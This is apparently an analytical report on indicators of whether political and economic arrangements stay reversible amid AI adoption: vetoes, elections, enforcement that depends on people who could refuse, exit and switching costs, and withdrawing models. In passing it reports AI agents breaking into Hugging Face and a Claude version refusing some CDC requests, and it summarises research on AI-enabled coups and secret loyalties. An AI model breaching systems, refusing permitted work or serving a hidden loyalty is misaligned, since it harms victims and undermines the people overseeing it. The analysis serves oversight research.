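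A court that protects an election might also rule that cancelling an AI contract is unlawful. Because one institution can hold both kinds of veto, vetoes should be counted for each decision, not for each institution. The useful figures are how many independent actors must agree before a leader can extend their own power, and how many must agree before someone can withdraw an arrangement that has failed. Reversibility is shrinking if the first number falls or the second rises.

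The default outcome when actors disagree matters as much as the number of actors. Suppose three bodies each want to withdraw a disappointing AI system with probability 0.7, independently of one another. If withdrawal needs the consent of all three, its probability is 0.7³, or 34 per cent. If the law authorising the system expires unless all three renew it, any one of them can end the system, so the probability of withdrawal is 1 − 0.3³, or 97 per cent. The same three bodies have a veto in both cases. Tsebelis allows for this difference by noting that "default solution" is a more general term than "status quo".

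Expiry dates can also end systems that work well. If three bodies all had to approve a renewal, and each had only a 20 per cent chance of rejecting a good system, the system would lapse 49 per cent of the time. That may be acceptable for an experimental border-control system, which officials could restart later, but probably not for one that dispatches ambulances.

Hicken, Satyanath and Sergenti studied countries that had been forced to devalue their currencies, and found that economic recovery was more robustly associated with how many people the chief executive was accountable to than with obstacles to policy change. The association does not prove that accountability caused the recovery, and currency crises are very different from the AI transition. Still, the result is a reason to track separately whether a government has to answer to voters and how many institutions can block it.

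### How often incumbents lose

The simplest sign that voters can remove a government is that incumbents sometimes lose elections. Little and Meng cite research showing that incumbents almost never lost in the early nineteenth century but lost about a third of elections in the 2000s. In election data through 2020, they find that this rate has stayed roughly constant since the late 1990s. The winners' average share of votes or seats has, if anything, fallen.

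Election defeats are a much weaker indicator for a single country. If incumbents normally lose one election in three, a ruling party will win three in a row about 30 per cent of the time by luck or popularity alone. The chance of an unbroken run doesn't fall below 5 per cent until the eighth victory. With an election every four years, the eighth victory would come 28 years after the first, which is far too late to act on.

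Measures of fairness can change sooner. V-Dem asks experts to rate each national election from 0 (the official result had little to do with the will of the people) to 4 (the only faults were minor and largely unintentional). It also tracks the conditions for a fair vote. Among the 44 countries in decline, Nord and colleagues found that election authorities had lost autonomy in 25, governments had increased intimidation in 21, and the overall rating for free and fair elections had fallen in 20. Loss of autonomy by election authorities may therefore be a useful early sign, although the counts alone do not show which change came first.

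Attempts to evade term limits are a rarer but clearer sign that leaders are becoming harder to remove. Little and Meng report 234 cases between 2000 and 2018 in which a leader reached the end of a term and could not legally run again. In 60 of them the leader made a serious attempt to stay, and 34 of those attempts succeeded. All 60 took place in authoritarian or partly democratic countries, and the rate showed no clear trend. A leader usually has to make such an attempt in public, months or years before the term ends, which gives opponents time to organise.

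### Has democracy declined, or have experts become gloomier?

Little and Meng combined twelve fairly factual indicators, including incumbent defeats, multiparty competition and constitutional term limits, into one index. It kept rising slowly after 2000, while expert-based democracy scores declined modestly in the 2010s. They suggest that leaders may have turned to subtler methods that factual indicators miss, or that years of alarming news may have made experts rate more harshly. They suspect the second explains at least part of the gap.

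V-Dem's researchers reject much of this. Knutsen and colleagues argue that many of the indicators are so easy to satisfy that a country can decline a long way before its score changes. For example, five of the seven levels on one scale of legislative competition describe systems in which the opposition wins no seats. Constitutional rules can also mislead. Erdoğan adopted term limits in Turkey as part of an effort to centralise power. At least a quarter of the indicators are also missing for 43 per cent of country-years.

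They also argue that establishing facts takes judgement. When two people coded the same elections for the main dataset that Little and Meng used, they agreed 83 per cent of the time on average, but only 58 per cent of the time on the hardest question. Governments can also adapt to factual tests or falsify the figures. For example, researchers once looked for fraud by checking election results for suspicious patterns of digits, but officials who learn of the method can choose digits that look more random.

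Between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's electoral index clearly fell in 32 countries, rose in 11, and did not change significantly in more than 100. If bad news had made experts harsher in general, we would expect scores to have fallen in most countries. Fewer than 1.4 per cent of the experts changed their earlier scores on any of the variables examined, and those who did were not consistently more pessimistic. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* finds that V-Dem's coders are no more pessimistic about American democracy than other experts, but this comparison would not reveal a bias shared by the whole profession.

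Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested whether thinking about democracy worldwide makes experts rate the country they know best more negatively. They asked roughly half of 334 V-Dem experts about the world first and then about that country, and asked the others in the opposite order. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), those asked about the world first rated their country's trend at 0.31 and the others rated it at 0.35, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, thinking about global democracy did lower their ratings of trends in local restaurants, from 0.71 to 0.63.

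Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep pessimism about the world from affecting their judgments of their own subject. The experiment is reassuring but not decisive. Its margin of error for democracy runs from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, which includes the 0.08 drop for restaurants. A single survey question is also a much weaker influence than ten years of headlines.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, used observable facts to estimate the scores that experts would give. Little and Meng, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, describe the resulting trend as almost identical to their own. They also point out that none of their critics denies that electoral competition has stayed stable. In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Gorokhovskaia (2024) replies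 on behalf of Freedom House, another organisation that rates democracies, and attributes the different trends to the range of indicators. Little and Meng accept that this may be part of the answer, but ask why leaders who have weakened people's rights are not staying in power longer.

One possible answer is that voters punish them for it. In that case, elections are still correcting abuses that other institutions failed to block, so both sets of data could be right, but much would depend on elections. Little and Meng's election data end in 2020, so they cannot show whether the sharper American decline that V-Dem reports for 2025 is real. It makes sense to publish both kinds of measure and investigate when they diverge.

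### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

Nieman Lab, citing Poynter, reported that political campaigns in the run-up to the US midterm elections of November 2026 spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Groups affiliated with the Republicans, who held the presidency and both houses of Congress, accounted for about 90 per cent of the ads. Fortune reported that the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, and that more than 70 per cent did not disclose the use of AI. Some used AI in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including one of a Texas Senate candidate delivering an invented monologue.

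These figures show that campaigns adopted a new tool and often hid it, but not that incumbents became harder to defeat. The growth rate is so large mainly because the 2024 total was only about $60,000. The money was spent on promoting the ads, and nobody has shown how many votes the ads changed. Cheap video might even help challengers, who usually have less money than incumbents.

The Republicans' large share deserves attention, but Democrats may have chosen not to use the same tools. It would be more worrying if AI companies refused to serve one party, or if the governing party had access to better models or to government data on voters. To judge whether incumbents can still be voted out, one would compare how often they lost with the rate in earlier midterms, and check whether challengers could get on the ballot, raise money and reach voters. A deepfake that kept people from the polls would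 count as evidence of an unfair election, whatever it cost to make.

### Vetoes that officials can no longer use well

A legislature can keep all its formal powers but lose the ability to use them. For example, a finance ministry might use AI agents to draft a 20,000-page budget in a week and give parliament the usual month to approve it. Parliament would still have its veto, but if its committees had no comparable AI tools and no access to the data behind the budget, they could only reject it entirely or approve it without proper scrutiny. Polity and Henisz's index would show no change. V-Dem's experts might eventually record the loss when they assess whether the legislature investigates in practice, if they noticed it.

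The executive could gain a large advantage over the legislature and courts if it gets better models. Suppose a government department has a contract for a developer's unreleased models while legislators and judges use public versions that are six months behind. METR found that the length of tasks AI can handle doubled every 3.6 months. At that rate, the department's AI could handle tasks about three times as long as the public versions could. A legislature could track this gap by publishing which models each branch may use and how old they are. It could also test whether its own committees catch planted errors.

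Speed creates a similar problem for courts. Suppose a court needs 120 days to rule on whether a ministry may replace its caseworkers with AI, and the ministry needs 300 days to dismiss the staff and move the files. If the court rules against the ministry, most of the old system still exists. If AI cuts the changeover to 60 days, the court issues the same ruling two months after the old system has gone. The judges are as independent as before, but they can no longer restore the old system. A useful indicator would be the share of rulings against the government that courts issue while they can still undo the action.

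Researchers could collect such facts faster than they can produce annual ratings. Democratic Erosion (2025), in its measurement guide, recommends using data on individual events to show how erosion and resistance unfold. These events could include a ministry ignoring a court order or refusing to hand over an AI system's records. The guide warns that such data are hard to add up and compare across countries, so they would suit a warning system for a single country better than a world ranking. Officials and soldiers who refuse unlawful orders are another check that constitutional indices leave out.

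### Checks on AI companies

All these indices describe limits on governments, but an AI company can also make decisions that are hard for others to undo. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Henisz's wider index counts regional governments like California's as possible checks on national policy, but it does not cover their power over companies, so a country's score would be the same even if no one there could sue an AI developer.

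The lawsuit shows that at least one government is willing to challenge a leading developer, but not yet that the challenge can change what the developer does. That depends on whether the court can obtain OpenAI's internal records, whether it can order changes during the case, and whether OpenAI has to comply before it replaces the models at issue. About four months passed between the break-in and the lawsuit, slightly longer than METR's time horizon takes to double.

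Researchers could use dates like those to measure checks on AI companies. For each serious incident, they could record how long an outside authority took to learn of it, demand evidence, bring a case and impose a binding change. They should include incidents that led to no case, since counting only lawsuits would make enforcement look stronger than it is. If the time to a binding change kept growing while developers released new models every few weeks, authorities would increasingly be ruling on systems the companies had already replaced.

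## How far does enforcement still depend on people who could refuse?

A court's order to a ministry or a president's order to the army has no effect until other people carry it out. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this has always limited rulers, since even dictators have needed soldiers, civil servants and a working population, any of whom might refuse. AI systems that did these jobs and obeyed a single person would remove that check.

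Davidson and colleagues worry most about the armed forces, where drones and robots could take orders from a small group. AI systems in government offices could also help with surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents, and AI workers could keep the country running through a general strike. A ruler could use AI to replace loyal supporters, who are often best placed to depose him. The argument is about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy. How many people enforcement needs today is a separate question that researchers can measure.

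### When refusal works

On 18 August 1991, Soviet hardliners, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. The next morning they announced that they had taken power and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with a large crowd outside. The plotters wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to lead an assault on the building on the night of 20 August. Alpha's officers declined, several army commanders stalled, and the assault never happened. The troops began to leave the next day. Some commanders may have exaggerated their defiance once it was clear who had won, but the plotters could not get anyone to take the building even though they had tanks.

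Refusal does not always stop enforcement. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The Chinese leadership replaced and later imprisoned him, and his troops went in under other officers.

Refusals stop an operation only if the ruler can't find enough replacements. Suppose clearing a city centre takes 1,000 soldiers and 1,200 are available. The operation fails if 201 of them, about 17 per cent, refuse. If the same job takes ten drone operators and 40 are available, 31 of them, about 78 per cent, have to refuse. Even if operators are as willing to disobey as soldiers, their disobedience is much less likely to stop the operation.

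### Five measures

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People per unit of enforcement | Staff hours per arrest, fine or benefit cut | It also falls when an agency cuts paperwork or hires contractors |
| Penalties without human review | Share of penalties that took effect before any official examined them | An official may have clicked "approve" without reading |
| Overturn rate | Share of automated decisions that reviewers change | It is low if the system is accurate, but also if reviewers are careless |
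| Authorisations to use force | People who must separately agree | One superior may be able to dismiss them all |
| Control over model instructions | People who can change what a system will do, and people who must approve the change | Someone may have technical access that the rules do not mention |

The legal authorisations an action requires should be counted separately from the people needed to carry it out. In the United States, the president alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons, so only one legal authorisation is needed. But the officers in a missile launch centre still have to turn their keys. An automated launch system would remove the need for those officers without any change in the law.

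The overturn rate is the easiest of these figures to misread, because it can fall either when the software improves or when reviewers miss more of its mistakes. Suppose an agency's software issues 10,000 penalties a month, of which 500 are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the wrong ones. They overturn 400 penalties, or 4 per cent. A year later they overturn only 80. If the software now makes only 100 mistakes and reviewers still catch 80 per cent of them, 20 wrong penalties get through. If it still makes 500 mistakes and reviewers catch only 16 per cent, 420 get through.

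Planted test cases can distinguish these possibilities. If testers planted 200 wrong penalties against fictional people, the careful reviewers would reject about 160 and the careless ones about 32. The margin of error is at most seven percentage points, so the test would also reveal a much smaller decline. The planted mistakes have to resemble the software's real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise the test.

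Airports already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security reportedly got mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a problem that a count of bags searched would not have revealed.

Spotting a mistake is also easier than defying a superior. To test for defiance, an inspector could send a police unit an order to detain someone without the required warrant, then step in before anyone acted on it. The result would still be imperfect evidence, because officers who question a routine order might obey a minister in an emergency.

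No international statistics cover all five measures, so the present degree of automation has to be judged from individual cases. These suggest that automation has gone furthest in paperwork. Ten years ago, Australian software was already issuing welfare debts without human review. By contrast, Claude summarised information for the US military but, according to Scientific American, could not fire weapons.

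### Facial recognition and protest in China

China offers rare statistical evidence of what automation does for the police. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news from 2014 to 2020 with government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019. The records included 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter.

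It is harder to tell whether the technology then reduced unrest, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at the effect of weather that made protests more likely, since police cannot control the weather. Such weather increased unrest everywhere, but the increase was about a quarter smaller for each additional standard deviation of facial recognition the police already had. It was smaller by more than half for each additional standard deviation of facial recognition and cameras combined. Cameras alone did not have this effect. AI purchases by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, did not have it either, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects well-run prefectures buying more technology and having fewer protests.

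The one-quarter reduction is borderline statistically significant in some versions of the analysis, and prefectures did not receive the technology at random. Beraja and colleagues do not credit AI with China's political stability as a whole. Still, the result means a fall in protests is poor evidence that people have become happier with their government.

The finding most relevant to refusal is that police departments hired significantly fewer people one year after buying facial recognition, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This fits Davidson and colleagues' argument, but hiring can fall while the total number of officers stays high, and police still needed people to make arrests.

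### How Australians stopped Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt, which involved no AI, to claim back welfare payments. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and was then unemployed for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

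Officials had previously investigated such mismatches, often by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week at the peak.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful, and front-line staff complained that the debts were wrong. The scheme continued despite their objections because the software could send the letters without their help. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts, but the department carried on and did not appeal to a level where the rulings would have become public.

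Pressure from outside the department ended Robodebt. Recipients shared their stories online, journalists and parliamentary inquiries investigated, and legal aid lawyers took test cases to the Federal Court. In November 2019, the government stopped relying on averaged income alone and conceded in court that one woman's debt was unlawful. It eventually refunded or cancelled about A$1.8 billion in debts claimed from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

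Automation made the scheme larger but also made part of it easier to undo. Because the debts rested on the same formula, one concession undermined hundreds of thousands of them. If thousands of officials had each made different mistakes, lawyers would have had to argue the cases one by one. But the scheme ran for more than three years after its full launch in 2016, and stopping it required courts and journalists the government did not control. Some of the harm was permanent. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt claims.

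The share of debts issued without human review could have given a warning within months. The tribunal rulings were also a useful signal, but the department had little reason to publicise them.

### Can suppliers refuse instead?

If AI takes over work from officials and soldiers, the companies that supply it might refuse in their place. The clearest test so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) reports that Claude sorted satellite and drone images and helped analysts identify possible targets.

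In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and gave it three days to agree. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

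Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk to national security.

Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, though she accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington then voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority took seriously Hegseth's fear that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic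 asked for a rehearing on 13 October and that the case was still open in November.

Meanwhile, the department replaced Claude. It had planned to finish by the end of August, but 吳 reports that it had moved only about 90 per cent of its classified work by September and still used Claude in operations against Iran until early October. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) calls the migration fast-tracked. Technicians had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any replacement needed security approval before handling classified material, according to Scientific American. 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that by 5 October the department had stopped using Anthropic's products and expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

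Anthropic's refusal therefore caused the department about seven months of trouble but did not leave it without AI. Like General Xu, the company was replaceable. It would have had more power if it had fewer rivals at the frontier, so growth in the number of developers can weaken this check, though it also gives other customers more choice. Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the same limits on the day of the deadline. His statement is weak evidence that OpenAI would also refuse, and the terms of its contracts would be better evidence.

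Anthropic was also in a weaker position to refuse than a soldier, who usually knows what the order is. Anthropic could see little of how the department used Claude, and its limits existed only in the contract, so it had no technical way to block a forbidden use.

Whether suppliers should have this power is debatable. Trump and Hegseth objected to a private company dictating how the military fights, and nobody elected Anthropic. A company that can block the surveillance of citizens might also block a sensible policy that hurts its profits. But a government that can punish refusal heavily will probably face fewer refusals. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. To track how well suppliers work as a check, researchers could record the limits in each contract, how long the government would need to replace the supplier, and what refusal has cost.

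### Could automation make enforcement more lawful?

People who can refuse unlawful orders can also refuse lawful ones. In 1957, the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black pupils out of a school that a federal court had ordered to admit them. Officials also take bribes, act on personal grudges and treat similar people differently. An automated system could apply one rule to everyone and record every decision. Testers could give it ten thousand unlawful orders in an afternoon and count how many it carried out, which would be impossible with a police force.

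These advantages last only as long as the system's instructions stay the same. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The fix was sensible, but the same power over a model could be used to remove a refusal that protects the public. A ruler who wants a thousand soldiers to behave differently has to persuade or replace many of them, while changing a thousand copies of a model may take one edit. The number of people who can make that edit alone, and whether anyone outside the organisation sees a record of it, are therefore among the most important things to track.

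Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Whether several suppliers protect the public depends on how a government combines their systems. Suppose two systems each have a 30 per cent chance of refusing a particular unlawful order, independently of each other. If both must approve before anyone can use force, the chance that at least one blocks the order is 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent. If the government can use whichever system agrees, the order fails only if both refuse, a chance of 0.3², or 9 per cent.

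## Can citizens, firms and AI users still leave?

People who cannot block a decision may still be able to escape it. A citizen can emigrate, a firm can move abroad or change suppliers, and an AI user can switch to another system. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining from within "voice". Exit lets people undo an arrangement for themselves, and those in charge may change it for everyone if they fear losing people.

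Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) that voice suffers badly when an organisation loses its most valuable members or the customers who care most about quality. If the parents who would have fought for a better state school send their children to a private one, the remaining parents lose their best advocates.

Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* argues that governments respond best when leaving is either very easy or impossible. If it is very easy, they respond to avoid losing people, and if it is impossible, people have to organise. In between, leaving is too hard to be a serious threat, but some of those who might have led a protest can still go. This is theory, and Schoppa calls for experiments to test it. If it is right, anyone tracking how hard it is to leave should also track whether complaints still change anything.

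### A legal right to leave and a usable one

People can use a legal right to leave only if they have somewhere to go, can afford the move and can take what they need with them. A nurse with a valid passport may be stuck because no other country recognises her qualifications. All these conditions can get worse without any change in the law.

The legal right to leave is the easiest part to measure. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025) cites V-Dem data showing that 79 per cent of autocracies restrict their citizens' foreign travel at least somewhat, compared with 4 per cent of democracies. Michel, Miller and Peters (2023), in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, found that about two-thirds of autocracies had recently used exit visas, no-travel lists or other restrictions, usually on passports. Their data come from the US State Department's human rights reports and stop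 in 2020.

National scores don't show which people are prevented from leaving. China confiscated the artist Ai Weiwei's passport in 2011 and returned it in 2015, while most Chinese citizens' right to travel stayed the same. Counts of refused passports and exit bans, broken down by occupation, would show more. Governments that misuse these powers have little reason to publish such counts, so lawyers and journalists would have to collect many of the cases.

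Capital controls can deter people from leaving a country by making it hard to take their savings with them. If a country lets each adult take out $50,000 a year, a couple with $500,000 needs five years to move it. The Chinn-Ito index scores countries' financial openness using the International Monetary Fund's yearly record of restrictions, but a yearly index can miss controls that a government imposes over a weekend.

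Movable wealth also gives its owners power. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman (1978) notes that Montesquieu welcomed this power because he thought rulers had to govern more wisely once merchants could send their wealth abroad. Hirschman adds that the rich can use the same threat to block taxes and social reforms. If AI shifts income from wages to capital, the people with the most influence may find it easier to leave while everyone else finds it harder. Exit measures should therefore track how easily a household with average savings can leave.

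Other states' willingness to admit people is harder to summarise. Popular passport rankings count the countries a person can visit without a visa, but a tourist usually has no right to stay and work. Approval rates and waiting times for residence permits would be more useful. They could worsen quickly if AI reduced other countries' need for foreign workers.

### East Germany before and after the Wall

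In its first years, East Germany lost about 250,000 people a year to West Germany. The government outlawed emigration in 1952 and began sealing the border between the two countries, but people could still cross between East and West Berlin. In August 1961 it built the Berlin Wall, and emigration fell to between 25,000 and 40,000 a year.

Hirschman compares this with Ireland, where emigration reached 15 people per thousand a year in the late 1950s. The Irish government responded with a plan to develop the economy and give people reasons to stay. Emigration then fell, though perhaps partly because there was less work in Britain. Heavy emigration can therefore lead a government either to improve conditions or to stop people from leaving.

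In East Germany, the number of open exit routes would have been a better warning sign than the number of people leaving. About 30,000 people left in July 1961, the last full month before the Wall, so exit would have looked easy. But after 1952, leaving depended mainly on the border between East and West Berlin, which the authorities could close in a night.

After 1961, the East German government decided who could leave. Michel and colleagues studied more than 500 randomly selected applications to emigrate and found that active opponents were more likely to get permission, while professionals were less likely. Opponents were also more likely to be punished for applying. A rise in exit permits could therefore mean that the government was removing its critics.

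This policy eventually backfired. After a 1983 reform, about 65,200 more people left than otherwise would have. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* finds that ordinary crime then fell in the counties that had lost the most people, but attempts to cross the border illegally rose sharply in later years. The comparison is not a clean experiment because the government chose who left, but petitions also suggest that the departures made more people want to follow.

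Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) describes how mass flight and mass protest together brought down the East German regime in 1989. Pfaff's *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* argues that the departures gave protesters something to rally around. Exit can therefore weaken protest at some times and trigger it at others.

East Germany built the Berlin Wall largely because it needed its workers. A government whose economy ran on AI might let them leave. Losing a tenth of its workers would reduce its revenue by roughly 5 per cent if half of that revenue came from taxes on work, but by only 1 per cent if a tenth did. Freedom-of-movement scores could then improve just as emigration stopped putting pressure on the government. Tracking the share of revenue from taxes on work would help to show whether emigration was losing this effect.

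### Firms that depend on foreign suppliers

A firm can escape a government by relocating, but its factories, licences and local customers may have to stay behind. It may also keep the same AI supplier. If a German company moves to Singapore and still runs on an American model, it has a new tax authority, but the US government can still restrict its access to AI.

Suppliers can cut customers off quickly. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Windsurf stayed in business by using other models and other routes to Claude.

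Governments can also cause a cut-off, even when they govern neither the customer nor the supplier. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara. The company went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft soon restored the services. These were ordinary office services, but a supplier could suspend access to an AI model in the same way.

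A useful measure for firms is the time they need to replace a supplier minus the notice they would get. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude. A firm that needed the same time but got only 30 days' notice would have no working system for about six months. An open-weight model on the firm's own hardware could shorten that gap if the firm had already tested it.

### What it costs to change AI providers

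Customers who switch AI providers lose money, time and performance. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) lists the tasks involved: retraining and re-evaluating models, adapting core parts of an application, rebuilding workflows and retraining staff. Providers also bundle models with analytics and developer tools, so a customer may have to replace several products at once.

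Suppose an insurer uses AI to process 20,000 claims a month and pays its provider €60,000. A rival provider offers the same service for €45,000. The figures in this example are invented to illustrate what to count.

| Item | Assumption | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit fee | Charged by the old provider | €5,000 | – |
| Data export and conversion | 30 days of work at €600 | €18,000 | 3 weeks |
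| Rebuilding instructions and software links | 60 days of work at €600 | €36,000 | 6 weeks |
| Re-testing | Staff check 3,000 old claims, 20 minutes each at €45 an hour | €45,000 | 4 weeks |
| Retraining staff | 100 people for 6 hours at €40 an hour | €24,000 | 1 week |
| Downtime | Staff process 2,000 claims by hand at an extra €20 each | €40,000 | 2 days |
| Lost performance | The error rate is 3% instead of 2% for three months: 600 extra errors at €70 each | €42,000 | 3 months after the move |

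The move costs €210,000 and takes about 14 weeks to prepare. At a saving of €15,000 a month, it pays for itself after 14 months. The cost of moving also lets the old provider charge more than an equally good rival. Spread over two years, €210,000 is €8,750 a month, so an insurer planning over that period saves money by leaving only if the price difference is larger than that.

Firms could repeat such an estimate every year and check it by running a few hundred real cases through another provider's system. This would reveal rising switching costs before anyone needed to switch. Counting customers who leave is less informative, because few will leave whether the provider is very good or has trapped them.

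### How lock-in could weaken oversight

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how switching costs affect safety. In the model, an AI supplier decides how much to spend on preventing harm, and its customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. Evidence of harm is useful to the customer only if it can lead to compensation or a credible threat to leave. The customer's effective recourse is δ/(1 + s), where δ is the share of the harm it could recover with evidence if switching were free and s is the switching cost. As s rises, monitoring becomes less worthwhile, so the supplier faces less risk of a penalty and spends less on prevention.

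In their example, δ is 1, so cutting s from 9 to 1 raises effective recourse from a tenth to a half. Monitoring rises from 0.03 to 0.10 on the model's scale, and the probability of harm falls from 0.37 to 0.27. Adding strong independent audits would reduce that probability to zero, even if switching costs stayed high, because the audits do not depend on the customer's monitoring.

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real companies. The model has only one supplier and treats switching costs as fixed, so it cannot show how competition would change them. Its mechanism is plausible, but nobody has yet shown how large the effect is in practice. Monitoring would also be an ambiguous indicator by itself, because in the model it is almost zero when customers are locked in and exactly zero when audits have eliminated the harm.

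### What the EU Data Act changes

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, requires providers of cloud and similar data-processing services to help customers switch. A contract can require at most two months' notice, after which the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. If 30 days is not technically feasible, the provider can take up to seven months. Customers can take their data with them, but not the provider's trade secrets.

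Since January 2024, providers have not been allowed to charge more for switching than it costs them. From 12 January 2027, they must not charge for switching at all, although contracts can still include early termination penalties.

In the insurer's case, the ban would save €5,000 of the €210,000. Rules on data formats and open interfaces might save more by making conversion easier, but the insurer would still have to re-test the new system and retrain its staff. It is also unclear how far the right to data extends to a model the provider has adapted for one customer. The Act's switching rules mainly help customers who choose to leave, so they offer little protection to those whose supplier drops them.

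### Do AI coding tools make leaving easier?

AI can do part of the work of switching. If coding tools halved the time and cost of converting the data and rebuilding the software links, the insurer's bill would fall to €183,000 and its preparation time to nine and a half weeks. Re-testing would then be the largest cost.

AI tools also help firms write software they would otherwise rent. In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, Klotz (2026) argues that a firm that owns its code depends less on a software vendor but more on the companies that supply AI models and computing power. Klotz considers the new dependence less binding because the code is portable and several AI providers offer similar capabilities. Meanwhile, software vendors are adding AI features that make their products harder to leave.

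Klotz's argument is conceptual and does not rest on measured switching costs. It seems right for routine software, which many models can maintain. It is weaker for work that needs the best models, since only two developers were within three months of the frontier in September 2026. A firm's staff may also lose the ability to maintain the code without AI. The firm could then change providers easily but would still depend on having one.

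### When every destination uses the same systems

Leaving helps only if the alternative is different. Suppose five employers each use a hiring system that wrongly rejects a qualified applicant with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same person is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same model in the same way, the chance is 1 in 5, even though the applicant still has five employers to choose from.

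The same problem affects firms and citizens. An insurer that moves to a cheaper claims service to escape a particular model may find that the new service runs on the same one. Someone who emigrates to get away from an unfair benefits system may face it again if the new country buys from the same supplier. Hopkins and colleagues warn that when many industries rely on the same few providers, a single failure can become a crisis for all of them.

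Regulators could therefore count the systems behind the available choices. If six of ten services use one model, three use a second and one uses a third, the HHI is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, and the effective number of choices is about two. That number is only a rough guide, because two firms can give the same model different instructions. Sending identical test cases to all ten services would show how often the rest would also turn away someone turned away by one.

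## Could AI systems still be withdrawn once people depend on them?

If every available service runs on the same AI model, users cannot avoid it by switching services, and the only remedy left is to withdraw the model. Some copies may be out of reach, users may refuse to give the model up, or there may be nobody left who can do its work. These obstacles need to be measured separately because each can occur without the others.

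### Copies that nobody can recall

Runway, an AI company, published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 as an open-weight model in 2022. In August 2024 it deleted its official copy from Hugging Face. People who had already saved the files put them back online.

A model is hard to withdraw once many people have copies, because they would all have to agree to delete them and one surviving copy is enough to make more. If each copyholder independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of deleting the model on request, the chance of every copy disappearing would be 37 per cent with 1,000 copyholders and about 1 in 22,000 with 10,000.

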